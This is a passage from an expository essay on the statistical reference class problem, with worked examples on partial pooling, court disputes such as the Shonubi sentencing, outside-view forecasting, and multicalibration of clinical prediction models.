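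When each programme has only one number, the analyst cannot split the data but can sometimes divide the number itself. If the result Y has a standard deviation of 1, the analyst adds Y/2 to a random number drawn with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. This sum and the remainder of Y are independent, and each averages half the true effect. The analyst can choose the winner from the sums and estimate its effect from the remainders.

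The exact conditional method also requires a written rule for how the data led to the question, because the analyst must work out which other datasets would have led to the same question. No one could write such a rule for the de Berk case, where suspicion grew partly out of gossip about her personality. Splitting the data doesn't require a rule, however haphazard the search was, but the first part must not influence the second. It did influence the Red Cross records, because the people who assembled them already knew whom they were looking for.

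## Rules for choosing a reference class

Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, leaves open how much similarity to trade for reliability. Liu and Meng (2015) analyze this trade-off in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?* They imagine a doctor who wants to predict how a patient, Mr Payne, will respond to a new treatment. Mr Payne is 50, weighs 200 pounds (91 kg) and exercises once a month. The doctor has the results of a clinical trial, but a 12-year-old girl's response in the trial is a poor guide to his, and perhaps nobody in it matches him in every respect.

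### Relevance against robustness

If the doctor uses the average response of some group of trial patients, the prediction can go wrong because those patients differ from Mr Payne, or because there are so few of them that their average is largely luck. Liu and Meng call the first risk a lack of relevance and the second a lack of robustness. Matching on one more characteristic improves predictions, on average, if

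(difference between the two groups' true averages)² > (error in the narrow group's average)² − (error in the wide group's average)²

where each term is an average over all patients. The left side is the gain in relevance and the right side is the loss in robustness.

Suppose the treatment lowers blood pressure, and responses within any group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The squared error from luck is then about 100 divided by the number of patients. The other figures below are invented.

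| Characteristics matched | Patients | Squared error from unlike patients | Squared error from luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 36 | 0.25 | 36.25 |
| Age | 100 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Age and weight | 25 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Age, weight and exercise | 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The doctor should match on age and weight but not exercise. Matching on exercise as well would remove the remaining error from comparing unlike patients, but it would leave only four people in the reference class.

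A real doctor can't fill in the third column because it depends on the true averages of the narrow groups. Those groups are small, so their averages are hard to estimate precisely. The answer also depends on the order in which the doctor adds characteristics, and Liu and Meng call finding the best order an even harder question. They doubt that any one degree of matching suits every problem.

Liu and Meng see the same trade-off in the dispute over conditional inference. A Bayesian judges a method only by imaginary datasets identical to the real one, which is complete matching. A statistician who averages over every dataset the experiment might have produced does no matching. Cox's scientist matches partially, by considering only readings from the instrument actually used, and Liu and Meng prefer compromises of that kind.

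### Partial pooling

The doctor does not have to choose a single row of the table. Suppose that 3 of 12 patients who closely match Mr Payne had a bad reaction, which is 25%, while the rate in a much wider class is 10%. Partial pooling combines the two by treating the wide class as a number of extra cases:

combined rate = (events among the close matches + K × wide rate) / (close matches + K)

K is the weight of the wide class, measured in cases. If K is 40, the wide class contributes 4 events in 40 cases. Adding 3 events among 12 close matches gives a combined rate of 7/52, or about 13.5%. With 30 events among 120 close matches and the same K, the combined rate is 34/160, or about 21%. The wide class matters less as the number of close matches grows.

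The analyst sets the weight, and in doing so makes a claim about how much small groups within the wide class differ from each other. In the usual model, which assumes that their true rates follow a beta distribution, the weight is

K = p(1 − p) / s² − 1

where p is the wide rate and s is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates.

| Standard deviation of the groups' true rates | Weight of the wide class | Combined rate for Mr Payne |
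|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 224 cases | 10.8% |
| 4.7 percentage points | 40 cases | 13.5% |
| 10 percentage points | 8 cases | 19.0% |

If the middle row is right, the typical error over many such groups is 8.6 percentage points using only the 12 close matches, 4.7 using only the wide rate, and 4.1 using both. Most of the improvement comes from not relying on the 12 close matches alone.

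Data can help to set the weight when there are many small groups to compare. If every group of 12 had a true rate of 10%, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. If the true rates varied as much as a weight of 40 implies, the standard deviation would be 9.8 points. An analyst who sees 9.8 can infer a weight of about 40, but the two figures are so close that it would probably take a hundred groups or more to tell them apart. Liu and Meng make the general point that data can test an assumption about something that repeats often but not one about something that occurs once. They know of no agreed number of repetitions that is enough.

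Pooling also assumes that the narrow group is an ordinary member of the wide class. If the 12 patients share a mutation that is known to make the treatment dangerous, pulling their estimated rate towards 10% is a mistake. The result also depends on which wide class is chosen. A wide class with a rate of 20% and the same weight would give a combined rate of 21% instead of 13.5%. If there were 1,200 close matches, 300 of whom reacted badly, the choice would hardly matter, since the combined rates would be 24.5% and 24.8%.

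### Choosing between two classes in court

Parties to a lawsuit have a reason to disagree about the reference class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to prove that the spill at least doubled her risk. The lower her risk was before the spill, the easier this is to prove. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and the defendant will compare her with other smokers.

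Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A curve that passes through every point on a graph of students' grades and study hours fits those students perfectly but predicts the next group badly, because it also fits the first group's random quirks. A class that is too narrow fails in the same way. Statisticians have criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity. Nobody knows how to find the best possible model, but Cheng points out that a court only has to decide which of the two proposed classes is better.

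Suppose a study followed 1,000 women who were not exposed to the chemical, half of them smokers, and 20 smokers and 10 non-smokers developed cancer. The plaintiff, a smoker, wants one rate for everyone, which is 3%. The defendant wants separate rates for smokers and non-smokers, which gives 4% for smokers. If the plaintiff's risk after the spill was 7%, it more than doubled from a baseline of 3% but not from a baseline of 4%.

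Two widely used criteria are the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L. Here k is the number of rates estimated, n is the number of women and L is the likelihood of the data. Lower scores are better.

| | One rate for all women | Separate rates for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike criterion | 271.5 | 270.0 |
| Bayesian criterion | 276.4 | 279.8 |
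| Did the spill double her risk? | Yes | No |

The Akaike criterion favours the defendant's class and the Bayesian criterion favours the plaintiff's, so the two sides could argue about which criterion to use. Franklin (2010) makes a similar objection in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*. He accepts that Cheng's method is workable but thinks other methods in the statistical literature are equally credible. Still, a dispute about criteria is narrower than one about every possible class, and a court could settle it in advance for all cases. Neither criterion would pick a class based on an irrelevant trait, such as "women who own blue handbags" (adapted from an example of Cheng's), unless that trait predicted cancer.

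### The heroin in Shonubi's earlier trips

Cheng's leading example is the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers arrested at New York's Kennedy Airport in December 1991 after a flight from Nigeria. Over two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist weighed the contents of four and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. The sentencing guidelines also counted drugs from related trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on them.

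According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419 grams, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. The guideline range for the last trip alone was 78 to 97 months. When the appeal court rejected the multiplication, Weinstein held a long hearing on the statistics of 117 other Nigerians who had swallowed heroin and been caught at the same airport in the same period. They had carried 432.1 grams on average, which would make Shonubi's total about 3,452 grams.

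The government's expert also had a computer pick seven of the 117 at random, add up their loads, and repeat this 100,000 times. The total was above 2,712.6 grams in 75% of the draws. That calculation treats Shonubi's seven trips as if seven unrelated people had made them. If he carried the same amount each time, the relevant figure would be the share of the 117 who carried more than 388 grams, which could differ from 75%.

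All 117 smugglers had also been caught, and those with heavier loads may be easier to catch. Weinstein asked his fellow judges how likely this was. One of the experts he appointed filled 103 balloons with powdered sugar, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that smugglers probably start small and carry more with practice. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an increase for lying at the trial, the sentence was again 151 months.

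The appeal court rejected the sentence again. It required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried, such as his own records or admissions, and held that what 117 other people had done did not qualify. Its main reason was the severity of the guidelines, which punished him for conduct no jury had considered as if he had been convicted of it. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997) reports that Weinstein then reduced the sentence. Cheng's method could have shown which of two classes better predicted smugglers' loads, but the court had decided not to sentence Shonubi by any class of other people.

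### The toll collectors

The philosopher Mark Colyvan, with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, used the Shonubi case to raise the reference class problem in "Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?" Their objection is the one Venn raised about John Smith. Shonubi was a Nigerian smuggler at Kennedy Airport, but he was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors in general smuggle very little heroin.

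Franklin replies that a class should be defined by the features relevant to the outcome, meaning those associated with a difference in it. It was reasonable to believe that being a Nigerian drug courier affected the size of the load and that collecting tolls did not. Where there is no data on a feature, Franklin would have experts or cross-examination test such beliefs. This rule excludes the toll collectors, but it helps much less in choosing among rival classes that are plausibly relevant, such as first-time couriers or couriers who were never caught. Franklin says the problem is unsolved when two relevant classes conflict and there are no figures for their overlap, as with Alfred at the rodeo.

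The paper's title also suggests a moral objection, although Colyvan is mainly concerned with inference. *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004), a blog post about the case, points out that Weinstein used the statistics to set the punishment, not to establish guilt. It then asks whether people should bear heavy burdens because of features such as race or national origin, even when the inference is accurate. It concludes that a society will sometimes have to give up a sound inference because it doesn't accept the consequences. Criteria of predictive accuracy can't determine when to do that.

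### The outside view

Forecasters face the same choice when they plan a project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people who predict how long a task will take usually think through its steps and so overlook the many ways it could go wrong. They recommended what Kahneman later called the outside view, in which the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects and places the new one within the range of their outcomes.

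Kahneman described learning this from a team that was writing a school textbook. Its members, including an expert on curriculums, expected to need about two years. Minutes later, the expert recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had not thought of those teams when making his own forecast. The book took eight years.

Large construction projects provide many cases for the method. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2004 the British government issued guidance telling planners to raise their estimates based on such records.

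An early use of the new guidance was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost £320 million. The engineers who reviewed the plan gave it a 50% chance of costing no more than £357 million and an 80% chance of costing no more than £400 million. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed, so the comparison is rough, but the outside view seems to have been closer than the promoters' estimate, though still much too low. The engineers had warned that this could happen, because the guidance drew on projects that had already been approved, while the tram was at an earlier and riskier stage. One project can't show whether the method works, since a forecast with an 80% chance of being high enough should be too low one time in five. A fair test would need the final costs of many projects that used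 it.

People who dislike a forecast can always propose another reference class, which forecasters call reference class tennis. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, from the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a remarkable number of disputes end this way because each side offers the cases it intuitively finds similar. It recommends examining the causes at work in the case itself instead of comparing it with others. Defenders of the outside view reply that people judge so badly from the details that even a poor reference class is safer.

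Arguing over which reference class to use does more harm when the classes lead to different conclusions. Suppose planners estimate that a railway tunnel will cost £300 million. Past overruns on railways suggest a cost of £435 million, those on bridges and tunnels £402 million, and those on all transport projects, which averaged 28%, £384 million. The planners need a larger budget whichever class they pick. The choice matters more for cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine will revive them. A sceptic can class it with elixirs of life, which have always failed, and an enthusiast with medical advances that experts once thought impossible. The enthusiast's class includes only things that turned out to work, so it can't show how often such hopes succeed. The sceptic's class can't show this either if it includes only ideas that people now know to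 be false.

### Two models that disagree

Hospitals and insurers make thousands of predictions, and Roth and Tolbert use this fact to reduce the reference class problem. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's probability of returning within 12 weeks. The models seem equally good but often disagree.

Roth and Tolbert first define what it means for a model to agree with the evidence. A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class is close to the share of members who return. A model that predicts 20% on average for a class in which 30% return is inconsistent with that class. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a list, and the classes may overlap.

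The hospital can always make a model consistent with such a list. It finds a class where the average prediction is 10 points too low, adds 10 points to each member's prediction, and goes on to the next inconsistent class. Correcting one class can make another inconsistent, so the hospital may have to return to some of them. But every correction lowers the model's average squared error, or Brier score. Correcting a 10-point gap in a class that contains a tenth of the patients lowers the score by 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001. The score can't go below zero, so the corrections must end.

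Two models may still disagree after both pass every check on the list. Roth and Tolbert's answer is to turn the disagreement into a new class:

1. Collect the patients for whom the models' predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 points.
2. Separate those for whom the first model gives the higher figure from those for whom the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Count how many patients in that group actually return. The models' averages there differ by more than 5 points, so at least one must be more than 2.5 points from the truth.
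4. Correct any model that is wrong, add the group to the list of classes, and start again.

This invented example has 1,000 patients, 250 in each row. Model A uses only whether patients live alone, and model B uses only whether they have diabetes.

| Patients | Model A | Model B | Actually return | Both models after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone, diabetic | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
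| Live alone, not diabetic | 30% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Live with others, diabetic | 10% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Live with others, not diabetic | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

At first both models are calibrated at every rate they predict, and each has a Brier score of 0.15. They disagree about the two middle rows, and both are wrong there, since 15% of patients in those rows return. Correcting those rows makes the models agree about every patient, but their predictions for patients who live alone then average 22.5%, while 30% of those patients return. When the hospital keeps correcting this class and the others on its list until the predictions are consistent with all of them, both models reach the true rates and their Brier scores fall to 0.1375.

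If the hospital had stopped as soon as the models agreed, both would still have predicted a 30% chance of return for diabetics who live alone, when 45% of them return. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than predictions that match the actual rates in many classes.

The amount of data required is realistic for a large hospital system. Suppose the models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less, and the hospital wants them to agree within 5 points for 95% of patients. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes on the order of 800 rounds of correction, which a computer can run in seconds, and 34,000 cases. The number of cases does not depend on how many facts the hospital records about each patient, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 11. The cases must also resemble future patients, so the guarantee would not hold after a change like the one antibiotics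 made to the death rate from consumption.

The method works because the hospital can measure the return rate of a large group of patients about whom the models disagree, but not of a single patient. In the example above, the models may still differ by more than 5 points for one patient in twenty, and any given patient could be in that group. Even when the models agree about a patient, the patient's probability is not settled, because an unrecorded fact could divide the patient's row into people who nearly always return and people who rarely do. Roth and Tolbert accept this, but their result means that a hospital with two very different models need not act on one merely because it built that one first.

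### Searching for the class by computer

Some computer scientists have tried to have a program find the reference class for each person. *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025) describes a program that takes a set of past cases and one new case, then searches for a group that contains the new case and a simple rule that predicts accurately within that group. The rule uses only a few measurements, typically about two, so that a doctor can follow it. A simple rule may work well for one kind of patient even if none works for everybody. Huang and Juba cite research on a group of patients whose risk of gastrointestinal cancer was strongly linked to attributes that do not predict it in general.

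The search is hard because there are so many possible groups. Suppose the records contain 30 yes-or-no facts about each person. A group that contains Mr Payne can require its members to match him on any selection of those facts, which gives 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible groups. Each additional fact doubles the number. In 2020, Juba and Li showed that no efficient method can find a good class in general if classes can be defined by a list of conditions that must all hold.

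Huang and Juba therefore restrict the problem. They consider only groups that lie on one side of a dividing line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, and they assume that the data are spread fairly regularly. They prove that their method's error rate is then at most a constant multiple of the fourth root of the error rate of the best rule in the best group. This guarantee is weak, because the fourth root of an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is 10%, and the fourth root of 1 in 100 is 32%. The method did better in practice. On several standard sets of medical data, it was generally much more accurate than a single simple rule for everyone, and about as accurate as common methods that are harder to interpret.

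A program that searches many classes may also find one that looks unusual only by luck, which is the problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose 1,000 candidate groups have 20 members each, and the true rate of some outcome is 50% in all of them. If the groups were independent, the chance that at least one had a rate of 85% or more would be 72%. Huang and Juba limit this problem by requiring groups to have a minimum size. An analyst can also measure the chosen group's rate again on data that the program has not seen.

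### Choosing and reporting a class

All these methods leave some judgment to a person, who sets the weight in pooling, picks the criterion in court, or lists the classes to check. That judgment is safest when it follows from the question being asked, as when choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline for marine heatwaves.

The person should also choose the class before seeing the result. If a planner tries railways, tunnels and all transport projects, then reports only the class with the smallest overrun, readers can't tell that it was the best of three. A planner who finds a better class later can add it and say when they did.

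Naming a reference class means giving its members, place, dates and size. In Shonubi's case, an accurate statement would have been that 117 Nigerian couriers caught at Kennedy Airport between September 1990 and December 1991 had carried an average of 432 grams. That wording makes clear that the average leaves out couriers who were not caught.

Reporting the result under rival baselines shows whether the choice mattered. Mr Payne's doctor could report a 25% risk of a bad reaction among the 12 closest matches, 10% in the wide class and 13.5% for the two combined. If the doctor would withhold the treatment at a risk above 5%, all three figures lead to the same decision. If the limit is 12%, the decision depends on which class the doctor uses, and Mr Payne should hear that before he agrees to the treatment. The rival baselines should be ones an informed opponent would choose. Comparing the 25%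 only with the rates among 11 or 13 close matches would make the figure look much more secure than it is.
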